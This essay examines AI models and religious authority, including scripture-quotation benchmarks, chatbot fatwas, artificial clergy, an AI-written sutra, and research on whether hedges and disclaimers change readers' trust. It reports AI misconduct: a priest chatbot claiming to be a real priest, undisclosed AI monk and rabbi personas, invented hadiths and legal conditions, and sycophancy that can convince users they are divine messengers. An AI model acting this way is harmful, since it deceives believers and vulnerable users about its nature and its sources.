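Buddhist teachers often get their authority from a lineage of masters and students, which Zen schools trace back to the Buddha. The rules for texts are looser. A sutra is supposed to contain the Buddha's words or teaching, but *The Xeno Sutra* (Shanahan, Das and Thurman, 2025) notes that scholars and practitioners widely accept that many sutras date from long after his time. Buddhists also have a tradition of terma, hidden teachings that special individuals discover or receive in visions, so the canon can still grow, though not everyone can add to it.

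The right answer may also depend on the school of interpretation, as it can among the four main Sunni schools of law. How much any of this limits a model depends on whether it is quoting scripture, explaining a teaching, advising someone or writing something new.

### Quoting scripture

A model that misquotes the Quran attributes words to God that the Quran doesn't contain. *Ansari* (2026), which describes an Islamic chatbot, argues that a model "manufactures religious authority" when it invents a hadith, because believers care about the exact wording and source as well as the general idea.

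Mubarak and colleagues asked six models 251 questions in Arabic and told them to support their answers with verses and hadiths. Experts in Islamic studies then checked each quotation.

| | Verses quoted correctly | Hadiths quoted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, 7 billion parameters | 84% | 59% |
| Gemma 2, tuned by the Fanar team in Qatar | 65% | 38% |
| The same model with a search tool | 82% | 63% |
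| Jais, 13 billion parameters | 42% | 27% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5% | 0.5% |

Llama quoted 564 hadiths and got three right. The marking was strict. Even a wrong diacritic (one of the small marks that show vowels) counted as an error, though such a mark can change the meaning of a verse. All the models tested were small, and the three that did best had been built or tuned for Arabic.

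The models did worse on hadiths than on the Quran, which is one fairly short, standardised book. The hadith collections are much larger and more varied. The 2025 task ignored the names of narrators, so a correct text (matn) with an invented chain of narrators (isnad) could have passed. IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* describes the next edition, which also checks the chain, the claimed source and whether the quotation is relevant, because a model can quote a real verse in support of something the verse doesn't teach.

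Larger models are much more accurate on the texts. In *IslamicMMLU* (2026), scores on the Quran and hadith rise steeply from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. *Visual Sanad* (Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud, 2026) found an equally wide range across 12 models, which were shown pictures of a Quranic verse in English with a chapter and verse number. The verses were all real, but three quarters had the wrong number. GPT-5.5 accepted none of the wrong pairs and GPT-4o accepted 15%, while eight open models accepted between 52% and 99%.

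Abtahi and colleagues repeated each pair in six designs, some with patterned backgrounds or a header such as "Verified Qur'anic Citation", making this a rare test in which only the presentation changes. The header raised one open model's acceptance of wrong pairs from 69% to 89%. The same header lowered another model's rate from 51% to 34%, although a decorative background alone raised it to 66%. Unearned signs of authority can therefore mislead a model, but their effect is hard to predict, and they did not affect the strongest model.

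Chatbots can also leave out what a reader needs to check a quotation. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found missing references more often than outright invention. The chatbots would write "The Prophet said" without naming a book or giving a hadith number. Even if the saying is genuine, the reader has no chain of narrators to look up.

*Ansari* searches trusted collections before it answers, and its makers argue that a model built this way can cite only what it has retrieved. A search tool also made the Fanar team's model much more accurate at quoting hadiths, but the model still got more than a third of them wrong.

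### Explaining a teaching

An explanation of a religious belief doesn't have to come from someone ordained. An atheist can write a good textbook on the Trinity, and readers can learn from it what Christians believe. Whether an explanation is also an endorsement is a separate question.

Models can use scriptural language well. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda tested a system that researchers at the University of Texas had trained on over 1,000 hours of his lectures. According to America Magazine, he found that it "performed very well" and could find the moment in a video where he had made a particular point.

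The main danger is that a smooth explanation can hide a disagreement. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* reports that chatbots presented disputed legal opinions too confidently. Rabbi Gilah Langner told The Japan Times that Judaism has the same difficulty because its religious law has many interpretations. A reader who gets only one of them, written in the style of a reference book, may not realise there are others. The newspaper also spoke to a young Anglican who studies scripture with ChatGPT almost daily, against her pastor's wishes. She calls it "an added layer" and also has human mentors, whom she can ask about what the chatbot leaves out.

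### Rulings and advice

A fatwa is a ruling on Islamic law that a qualified jurist, or mufti, gives in reply to a question. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on such questions for each of the four Sunni schools. On average, 28% of GPT-4o's answers were fully correct, 53% were partly correct and 19% were wrong, with little difference between schools. A partly correct ruling may be the most awkward result, because the person asking can't tell which part to follow. Models also seldom declined to answer. In one test, the Arabic model Fanar declined only 4% of the questions and got 54% wrong.

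*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) found invented content in 27% to 38% of answers from a middle group of models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was highest, at 50% to 70% on average, for tasks that needed precise knowledge, such as listing all the conditions of a rule. When models lacked that knowledge, they invented plausible conditions.

Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but a correct answer still wouldn't be a fatwa. Mostafa Abdel Karim, who sits on a committee that advises Egypt's Grand Mufti, made this argument on television in July 2026. Vetogate's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء (فيديو)* (2026) reports his view that ChatGPT is a useful research aid but cannot replace scholars or be the final reference for a fatwa. One of his reasons is that specialists haven't fully reviewed its data, a problem developers could fix. But he also says a fatwa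 needs a jurist who understands the text and the circumstances, and compares relying on anyone else to seeing an untrained doctor.

*Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama*, a blog post by Layli (2026), reports that an official at Indonesia's religion ministry took a similar position that month, saying that young people may use AI to learn about Islam but should go to scholars and religious institutions for rulings. *Seeking a fatwa?* (Ata, 2026) reports that the Fatwa Council of the United Arab Emirates also told Muslims in July to seek rulings only from authorised institutions and licensed scholars. The council was warning about anonymous social media accounts, but chatbots are also unlicensed.

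In pastoral advice, which is less formal than a ruling, a model may add scripture depending on who is asking. *JaleesBench* (2026) gave models personal dilemmas that were not specifically religious. General models cited the Quran or a hadith in about 2% of their first replies. When the user was identified as a practising Muslim, the figure rose to between 64% and 98%, depending on the model. Many Muslims would welcome this, but the count did not distinguish real citations from invented ones. Believers therefore see far more signs of religious authority than other people with the same problem, whether or not the advice is any better.

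### Artificial clergy

Some developers go further and make a chatbot look like a member of the clergy. In April 2024, the American organisation Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", an animated character in a priest's collar who answered questions about the faith. Its president said they had chosen the character "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority", according to Catholic News Agency. National Catholic Reporter records that the organisation was also confident users would "not mistake the AI for a human being".

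A writer for The Lamp who tried to trip up the chatbot Father Justin found that it easily handled doctrinal questions, including ones about papal heresy and the Second Vatican Council. But it told Futurism that it was a real priest, and told one user that it was fine to baptise a baby in Gatorade. At least one user confessed to it and received what sounded like absolution.

The last two mistakes are of different kinds. Catholic baptism requires water, so the answer about Gatorade was false, and a better model would get it right. The absolution would have been invalid even if every word had been correct, because no priest gave it. Within days, Catholic Answers had changed the character from Father Justin to a layman called Justin. This removed the claim to be a priest but didn't make the answers more accurate.

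Later that year, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne put an AI Jesus in its confessional for two months. Visitors had about 900 conversations with a face on a screen that gave answers based on scripture, according to ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine*. It was an art project and, as heise online's *Art experiment* notes, expressly not a substitute for confession. The makers' paper, *Deus in Machina*, reports favourable reactions in a preliminary user study. But visitors had chosen to try it, and they could have enjoyed the conversation without believing that Jesus was answering.

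KSL's *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* describes a later commercial version, a video avatar whose makers trained it on the King James Bible and on sermons by preachers they haven't named. A Catholic or Baptist customer might well want to know who the preachers were.

Other characters don't disclose that they are artificial. One of them, Yang Mun, appears as an elderly monk in saffron robes and has more than 2.5 million followers on Instagram and a website that sells books and a healing programme. Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, couldn't find a disclosure when a reporter for America Magazine showed her the account. In one video, Mun recommends coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for back pain. Mirghafori called this "not Buddhist at all" and also objected to the robes, because people associate monks with truthfulness.

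"Rabbi Goldman", who had more than 1.5 million followers, used the look of an Orthodox rabbi, including a long grey beard, to spread an antisemitic stereotype about money and sell a $9 guide. Meta has removed the account. In both cases, the costume, face and setting may have persuaded people more than the language did.

An artificial guide can disclose what it is. Shaykh AI, a chatbot based on the teachings of a Sufi in Vancouver, replies when asked that it is not "a spiritual authority". Rabbi Mois Navon, who condemned the Goldman account, does not object to a tool trained on Jewish texts if users know it is artificial.

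### A sutra from a chatbot

The *Xeno Sutra* is a new text in a sacred style, and its readers know that an AI model generated it. In April 2025, Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, had a long conversation about consciousness with OpenAI's o3 model. He asked it to play "the being it wants to become", imagine meeting Maitreya, the future Buddha, and then recite Maitreya's message for humanity, a text of "linguistic invention and alien beauty". Shanahan generated four versions and chose the most striking.

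The result has twelve short verses that mix terms from Buddhism, physics and computing. It opens with the traditional "Thus have I heard" and later introduces a chant of four syllables and defines each one. The second syllable "is the mirror that remembers the face it has never seen".

Shanahan and colleagues, who include the Buddhist scholar Robert Thurman, read this line as an echo of a Zen riddle about the face you had before your parents were born. They interpret the four syllables as a story in which the world divides, thought reflects on itself, the Buddha awakens and silence returns. They also searched the web for 27 of the text's unusual phrases and found no earlier source for most, so the model probably wasn't copying whole lines.

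They call the text fiction and role play, and don't claim that it is a sutra "in any traditional sense", but they argue that it has meaning and value from a Buddhist point of view. It expresses emptiness, the doctrine that nothing exists independently of other things, through images and paradoxes that are worth reading closely. Buddhists traditionally accept that teachings can take endless forms, and they judge many of them without knowing who wrote them. On this view, a text gains value from the commentary it inspires.

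One objection is that any meaning in the *Xeno Sutra* comes from the person who wrote the prompts, the people whose writing trained the model or the readers who interpret the result. Shanahan and colleagues reply that they claim only that readers can find meaning in the text, wherever it comes from. This makes their conclusion easier to defend, but also weaker. Scholars as skilled as these might find meaning in almost anything, and people see some profundity even in spiritual phrases that a website has combined at random. The *Xeno Sutra* has a recurring pattern that random phrases lack, but a fairer test would have been to ask commentators who didn't know its source to interpret it alongside the three rejected versions and some poems by humans.

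Religious teachers who doubt that AI can teach focus on the teacher rather than the text. Sarvapriyananda was impressed by the system trained on his lectures, but he says a guru must have lived the teaching. He compares such teaching to lighting one oil lamp from another, and says AI can pass on information but "can't actually transmit spirituality". He wasn't responding to the *Xeno Sutra*, and the two views may be compatible, since a student could find the poem worth studying and still need a living teacher. The views would conflict if someone treated the poem as a teacher, or as a message that Maitreya had really sent.

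The ease of producing such texts is also a problem. Shanahan could easily have generated 400 sutras. Shanahan and colleagues recommend choosing one good text and studying it slowly, but the person who chooses it then takes over much of a tradition's role in forming a canon.

### Taking the output as revelation

Some users have believed that a chatbot was revealing spiritual truths to them. KQED describes self-proclaimed prophets who say they had awakenings through chatbots. It also interviews Miles Klee, a *Rolling Stone* reporter who investigated AI-fuelled spiritual delusions and the harm they did to users and their families.

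These reports show that it happens, but not how often or why. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) notes that it is hard to know who might have such delusions. A mystical style could contribute, since people expect revelations in texts written that way. But Shanahan received a very mystical text and didn't take it for a message from a deity.

Shanahan and colleagues put more weight on sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user. They write that if someone wants to believe a godlike being has chosen them as its messenger, the model may find a way to convince them. The user's state of mind and the strong impression that somebody is there also matter. A chatbot could tell a person in plain English that they have a special mission, so making its style less scriptural might not help much. Shanahan and colleagues advise users, especially vulnerable ones, to check their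 ideas regularly with family, friends or human teachers.

### When believers trust a machine less

A machine that preaches doesn't automatically get a preacher's credibility. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the theory that people believe religious leaders who make sacrifices for their faith. Celibacy, for instance, suggests that a person believes, because it would be an odd choice for someone who didn't, but a robot gives up nothing by being celibate.

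The first study took place at a 400-year-old Buddhist temple in Kyoto, where a robot called Mindar gives sermons. Visitors rated the robot's credibility at 3.12 out of 5 and the human preacher's at 3.51. Each visitor received 1,000 yen and could donate some of it to the temple. Among those who had heard the human, 80% donated, compared with 68% of those who had heard Mindar. The sermons were different, and Mindar's audience was less religious to begin with, but the gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

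At a Taoist temple in Singapore, Jackson and colleagues had a robot preach on some randomly chosen days and a human on the others. Both gave the same sermon, based on the *Tao Te Ching*, the central Taoist scripture. The 239 visitors rated the robot more than a point less credible than the human on a 5-point scale. They also thought less of the temple and donated less after hearing the robot.

The third study used a written sermon, without the robot's body or voice. Jackson wrote the sermon, and 274 people recruited online as Christians read it. Some believed that a preacher had written it, and others that an AI program had. Although both groups read the same words, they rated the supposed preacher's credibility at 7.55 out of 10 and the supposed program's at 4.40.

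This is good evidence that religious language alone doesn't give a machine a preacher's standing. It is weaker evidence about whether people believe what the machine tells them. The credibility questions were about whether the author was a good role model and believed the sermon, and a reader could answer no for a computer program while agreeing with every word. Readers' expected commitment to their faith fell from 6.41 to 5.41, a much smaller drop than in the author's credibility.

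The participants also believed they were dealing with a machine, but people who watch Yang Mun may not realize that they are. A woman in Toronto who came across him on Instagram and saved "a couple of his posts" thought he looked like an old teacher passing on the lessons of a lifetime.

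## When does writing in a genre count as endorsing what it says?

When Murray Shanahan asked a chatbot to recite a message from Maitreya, he had set up a performance and didn't treat the verses as the chatbot's opinion about the future Buddha. A parent who asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is safe, however, wants a true answer.

A sincere assertion is a statement that someone offers as true in their own voice. With a performative assertion, the speaker and the audience both understand that the speaker is doing something else, such as acting a part or arguing one side of a debate. Only a sincere assertion endorses a claim, because only then does the speaker put the claim forward as their own view and answer for it. (Philosophers also use "performative" in an older sense, for words that do something, as "I name this ship" does.)

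The speaker and the audience both have to understand that the words are a performance. If only the speaker does, the audience falls for a hoax. An audience can also mistake a sincere statement for a performance. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an actor in a scene about a fire who sees a real fire and tries in vain to warn the audience.

### Five requests

Suppose people send a chatbot these requests:

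- "Write an essay arguing that shops should sell paracetamol only in packs of eight."
- "Write a psalm of thanks for recovering from a fever."
- "What does Saturn in the sixth house mean in my horoscope?"
- "Write a legal opinion for Jane Carter on whether her landlord can evict her."
- "Write a model patient leaflet for paracetamol."

A request that names a genre or a framework doesn't settle which sentences in the reply are performative. One useful test is whether the text could still serve its purpose if a particular sentence were false.

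A model could write the psalm without endorsing what it says. The psalm's "I" may describe falling ill and being healed, but the user doesn't assume that this happened to the model. People write psalms for others to recite, and someone who prays this one makes the thanks their own, becoming what Goffman calls the principal. But readers may not treat everything in the psalm as part of the prayer. If it included a dose of medicine, a reader could act on it whatever they thought of the rest.

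The user asked for one side, so the essay's conclusion is performative, and the model can leave out the other side's best points. But if the essay claims that overdose deaths halved in a country that limited pack sizes, the user will expect this to be true and may repeat the figure to people who never saw the request.

When a user asks what Saturn in the sixth house means, the answer only has to be accurate about astrology. A chatbot can explain that astrologers associate the sixth house with health and daily work without believing it. The question is clearly about astrology, because adding "according to astrologers" wouldn't change what the user is asking. If the user then asks, "So should I postpone my operation?", adding those words would change the question considerably. The user may now want real medical advice, and an answer that stays within astrology could do harm.

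The legal opinion is harder, because lawyers write such opinions for clients to rely on. If Jane Carter is a character in a law student's exercise, "I advise you to stay in the flat" is part of the exercise and not real advice. If she is the user's sister and has received an eviction notice, she may follow it. The chatbot can't tell which is true from the wording of the request alone. The opinion should state the law correctly in either case, since the student also wants to learn the right law.

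People ask for model documents in order to copy them, so an AI asked for a "model" medicine leaflet should treat every factual sentence in it as sincere, even though the request looks like an exercise. A leaflet with the wrong dose fails at its purpose, and a user who asks for the form hasn't given permission to make up the contents.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic lists honesty among the aims of its constitution for Claude, a 2026 document describing the character and conduct the company wants from its models. The constitution limits the rule to sincere statements: "Honesty norms govern sincere assertions." Claude therefore isn't lying when it brainstorms, argues a side, writes persuasively, plays a role that the user has set up, or answers within "a framework whose presumption is clear from context". Anthropic's example of such an answer is explaining what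 a religious teaching means to those who believe it. The question about Saturn fits the same rule.

The blogger Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, describes a personal code of honesty with similar exceptions for playing devil's advocate or another character, and for games such as Diplomacy, where the players have agreed that they may deceive each other.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises one of these, honesty and transparency, as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". The model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one because it thinks they would like to hear it.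 So a user who asks for the case for smaller packs gets a one-sided essay, while a user who only seems to favour them should get a balanced answer.

The previous year's edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included an example in which a user writing a satirical article asks for official government statistics, and the model makes up an unemployment rate of 2.3%. OpenAI explained, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". By this reasoning, the figures in the persuasive essay are different, because that user asked for an argument but still expects the facts to be real.

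The 2025 edition also distinguished between changing a model's manner and changing its honesty. The model could take a request to talk like a realistic pirate as permission to swear, but only an explicit instruction could override the rule against lying. Under those rules, a request for a hospital leaflet would change the model's vocabulary but not its duty to be accurate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI probably still wants much the same behaviour.

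Anthropic and OpenAI seem to agree about most of the five requests. They may differ when a developer has set up a performance and the user doesn't know. In one example from OpenAI's 2025 edition, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model says no and argues against it. OpenAI accepted this reply but noted that the user might not know about the instruction and that its usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception.

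That reply isn't performative by the definition above, because only one side knows it is a performance. Anthropic's exception covers role play that the user has set up. It doesn't clearly cover this case, although Anthropic does let businesses give Claude a persona. Anthropic also comes close to banning Claude from lying at all, no matter who asks.

The two companies also differ in approach. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue, and thinks the contrast has grown. But OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Jane Carter's legal opinion is such a situation, and neither approach settles it in advance.

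Both documents describe the companies' aims, which their models don't always meet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec.

### Can a model assert anything?

Rules about sincere assertion apply to a model only if it can assert something sincerely, which many philosophers doubt. If they are right, a model's plain answer to a question about a dose doesn't express its own view, any more than a psalm it writes does.

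The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that chatbots are indifferent to truth, because a model produces likely text in the same way whether the result is true or false. They use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. They call speech without concern for truth "soft" bullshit, and "hard" bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and more tentative about the hard kind.

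One objection to calling models indifferent to truth is that developers also train them to be correct and give them tools for looking things up. Calling a process indifferent to truth seems odd if it changes whenever its results turn out false, even if the model itself has no concern for anything. Wyatt's *Output first* proposes setting aside Frankfurt's definition and judging models by the quality of what they produce. A reader could then condemn the 8-gram leaflet without first deciding what a model cares about. But this approach no longer distinguishes careful mistakes from careless ones, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the source again.

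Butlin and Viebahn deny that models can assert, because nobody can sanction them. They think an asserter must be open to sanction because assertion is a social practice with norms. For example, a doctor who keeps getting doses wrong will lose patients' trust and perhaps their licence.

Users mark chatbots' answers as bad and developers retrain models that make mistakes, which could count as sanctioning them. That depends on whether retraining is a sanction or a repair. Recalibrating a thermometer, for example, repairs it without punishing it. The question would be harder for a chatbot that remembered its users and adjusted its behaviour to win back their trust.

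A different approach is to treat everything a chatbot writes as role play. Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed this idea in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model can answer consistently without having settled on an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. So a chatbot that says "I'm thinking of a teapot" may have had no teapot in mind to be honest about.

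The idea of role play fits the psalm well, but it fits a chatbot's ordinary answers less easily. Developers train a chatbot to play much the same helpful character in every conversation. A person who played one part all day for years, and whose employer corrected every lapse, would look more like someone doing a job than like an actor. Calling a false answer role play also doesn't make it harmless. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds point out that this explanation would be little comfort to someone who had lost real money to a deceptive chatbot.

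Schlangen (2025) argues that language models can't assert anything and produce only "loose talk", because assertion requires personhood and models aren't persons. Schlangen also shows that someone who is sure that models do assert things could conclude from the first of these premises that models are persons. A critic who finds both conclusions implausible can instead deny that assertion requires personhood.

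Other philosophers look for a category between assertion and mere noise. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call it quasi-testimony. A machine produces quasi-testimony when its output seems enough like a person telling someone something, and when its designers have built it to meet a standard borrowed from human testimony. For example, passengers rely on an automated announcement of a departure gate, although nobody thinks the loudspeaker believes what it announces.

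The concept of quasi-testimony works less well for chatbots. Freiman and Miller wrote that machine assertion, unlike human assertion, is neither imaginative nor playful, and that it stays within the contexts its programmers prepared. That description fits a gate announcement, but a chatbot will write satire, a prayer and a dosing table in a single conversation, and a reader can't use the concept to decide which of these to rely on.

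Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong arguments both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions, and propose that they make "proto-assertions". The idea comes from child development. A toddler who says "doggy gone" is telling people something, but doesn't yet understand that a speaker should have reasons or take back a mistake. The comparison is imperfect because adults treat a toddler's remarks as assertions partly because this teaches the child to make real ones, while a chatbot may never take on a speaker's responsibilities, however fluent it becomes.

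Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends the view that talk with chatbots is a kind of fiction, in which people take part in make-believe. Williams and Bayne reject this view. An obvious difficulty for it is that a worried parent who asks about a dose isn't pretending. But people can learn facts from make-believe if the prop is reliable, and Mallory connects chatbots with scientific instruments, which also inform people without speaking to them.

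*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the claim in its title, but accepts that readers can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from those outputs. Whether a dose in a model's output is correct is therefore a separate question from whether the model can assert it.

### Who answers for the text?

If no model can assert anything, nobody may have endorsed the claim that 8 grams is safe, but readers can still reasonably hold somebody answerable for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline responsible for the information on its website. It did not have to decide whether a chatbot can assert anything.

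When a chatbot answers a question, the company that runs it is the most plausible endorser of the answer, because the company chose to offer the service and can test and change it. The most plausible endorser of a leaflet in a clinic's waiting room is the clinic, because patients can assume that somebody there approved it, whether a nurse or a chatbot wrote the first draft.

A company can be responsible for what its chatbot writes without believing it. The company should answer for a wrong dose. If the chatbot writes in an astrologer's style that Saturn affects people's health, nobody should complain to the company that this is false, but they could complain if the chatbot misreported what astrologers say. The distinction between sincere and performative assertion therefore matters even if models have no views of their own, because it helps settle which sentences people are entitled to rely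 on.

Löhr thinks something is still missing when humans answer for a chatbot, because the responsibility that comes with speech is interpersonal and directed at someone. A patient can ask a doctor "Why did you tell me that?" and expect reasons or a retraction. A company can pay compensation, but probably nobody there ever considered what the chatbot told the patient. *Beyond Bullshit* argues that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, because it lacks the capacities that a real one requires. This is a real loss for the patient, but the company must still make sure that any dose the chatbot gives is correct.

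### How copying removes the frame

The person who requests an imitation knows what they asked for. Somebody who later receives the text may not.

Suppose a pharmacy lecturer asks a chatbot for a patient leaflet with one dangerous mistake, as an exercise for students. The chatbot's leaflet allows adults "up to 16 tablets of 500 mg in 24 hours", which is 8 grams. Below the leaflet, the chatbot explains that the limit should be 8 tablets. The lecturer knows the dose is wrong, so at this point the false sentence is performative and deceives nobody.

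The lecturer copies the leaflet onto a slide and leaves out the explanation, because the students have to find the mistake themselves. The slide's title, "Spot the error", now shows that the mistake is deliberate, as the original request did. One student photographs the slide, crops out the title to make the small print legible, and sends the picture to a friend on the course. The friend isn't misled either, because they know about the exercise.

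Weeks later, the friend's father has a bad back and asks the family group chat how many pills he can take. The friend's sister finds the picture on a shared tablet and posts it. She believes what it says, so she is sincerely asserting words that were first written as a performance. Her father sees headings, bullet points and a maximum dose, and assumes a manufacturer wrote the text and a regulator checked it.

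No one in this chain lied. The chatbot did what the lecturer asked and explained the mistake, and the lecturer and the student each removed a piece of context for a sensible reason. The sister was careless, but she passed on what looked like an ordinary leaflet. OpenAI's 2025 rule against lying also barred a model from misleading "third parties", but a model can't predict that the father will see the text. The lecturer was best placed to prevent the accident, by printing a warning across the leaflet itself.

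How well a frame survives copying depends on where it is. The answer about Saturn mentions houses and planets throughout, so anyone who receives it can see that it is astrology. The psalm still looks like a prayer, though a reader might mistake it for an ancient one. The leaflet's frame was only in the request, the explanation and the slide's title, all easy to lose. Jane Carter's legal opinion might even look more genuine after copying, since it names a client and the new reader can't ask whether she exists.

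A frame inside the text can fail too. Three researchers cited the fake papers about bixonimania despite the jokes in them.

An argument written on request can also look like the model's own opinion when it is shared without the request. In another example from OpenAI's 2025 edition, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, and the reply recommends the limit outright, as the user wanted. If the user posts a screenshot of only the reply, other people may conclude that ChatGPT opposes tall buildings. They already know that a model wrote the text, so they would need to see the request to correct their mistake.

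The father has the opposite problem, because he doesn't know that a model was involved. Reading the leaflet more carefully wouldn't help him much, since only one number in it is wrong and he asked the family because he didn't know the right one.

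## Do hedges, disclaimers and labels change what readers believe?

A warning on the leaflet itself might have stopped the father from trusting it. Models already hedge particular answers, companies put a disclaimer under all of them, and websites label text as AI-generated. Some of these warnings make people more cautious, but that helps only if they doubt the right things.

Suppose readers rate the correct paracetamol limit at 80 out of 100 for truth and a wrong one at 70. Their discernment, the gap between the two ratings, is 10. A warning that takes 20 points off both ratings leaves discernment at 10 and makes readers doubt good advice as well as bad. A warning that takes 5 points off the correct limit and 30 off the wrong one raises discernment to 35.

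### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

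The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's. People in the first row never saw the AI's answers, so their figures show how often answers match without the AI's influence.

| | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Difference | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% | 43 points | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 67% | 22 points | 64% |
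| AI with impersonal hedges | 89% | 60% | 29 points | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90% | 52% | 38 points | 73% |

First-person hedges made people less likely to follow wrong answers but no less likely to follow right ones. They raised overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people followed wrong answers much more often than they would have reached those answers on their own.

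This result is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to come before a right answer as a wrong one, so people couldn't use it to tell which answers to reject. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also did better on unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges at all, so seeing a few hedges may have made them more careful in general. But the groups didn't differ significantly in their overall use of other sources, so checking may not fully explain the result.

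The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggested that hedges should work even better if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. Models would have to be trained to express uncertainty when it is warranted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2023 experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

First-person hedges worked best, but they also made people less willing to use the system. Average willingness was 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to avoid the more effective wording. Microsoft, where several of the researchers worked, still recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, though it warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire.

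How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on how strongly it is hedged. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people answering trivia questions could rely on a model's answer or look up the answer themselves. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The hedges in the medical experiment had a much smaller effect, perhaps because a full paragraph with links followed each one and gave people other reasons to believe the answer.

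A moderate hedge can even increase trust. In an experiment, 156 people playing the word game Codenames trusted advice that expressed medium uncertainty more than advice that expressed high or low uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate.

More detailed uncertainty signals aren't necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at finding its mistakes. When the marks were on the relationships stated in an answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the marks instead of checking the answer.

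### Warnings on every answer

A disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is easier to provide than a well-placed hedge, but it contains less information. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If every answer has the same disclaimer, a reader still has a 10% chance of getting a wrong one. If the chatbot instead hedges 6 of the wrong answers and 18 of the right ones, a quarter of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the rest. A general disclaimer can therefore help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only by making them examine the content more closely, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

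Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found that a warning can change what readers believe. They had ChatGPT write three answers to each of 54 questions, one correct, one with a subtle fabrication and one with a blatant fabrication. In one case, the subtle version changed the colour white to "pale violet" and the blatant version changed it to neon green. Each of the 419 participants rated 18 answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

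| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle inventions | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant inventions | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in both kinds of invented answer but not in the correct answers, so people got slightly better at telling invented answers from correct ones. With the warning, they still rated only 32% of the subtle inventions as inaccurate, up from 25%. They were just as willing to "like" or share an invented answer as they were without the warning.

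A disclaimer made little difference in a German experiment published in 2026. The 508 participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read a chatbot conversation about it. Some had first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. They found the chatbot about as trustworthy, and its information about as credible, as participants who saw no such warning did. They rated it slightly less objective, but the difference was below the threshold for a meaningful effect that the researchers had set in advance. More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had been told about the data sources, but excluding them barely changed the results.

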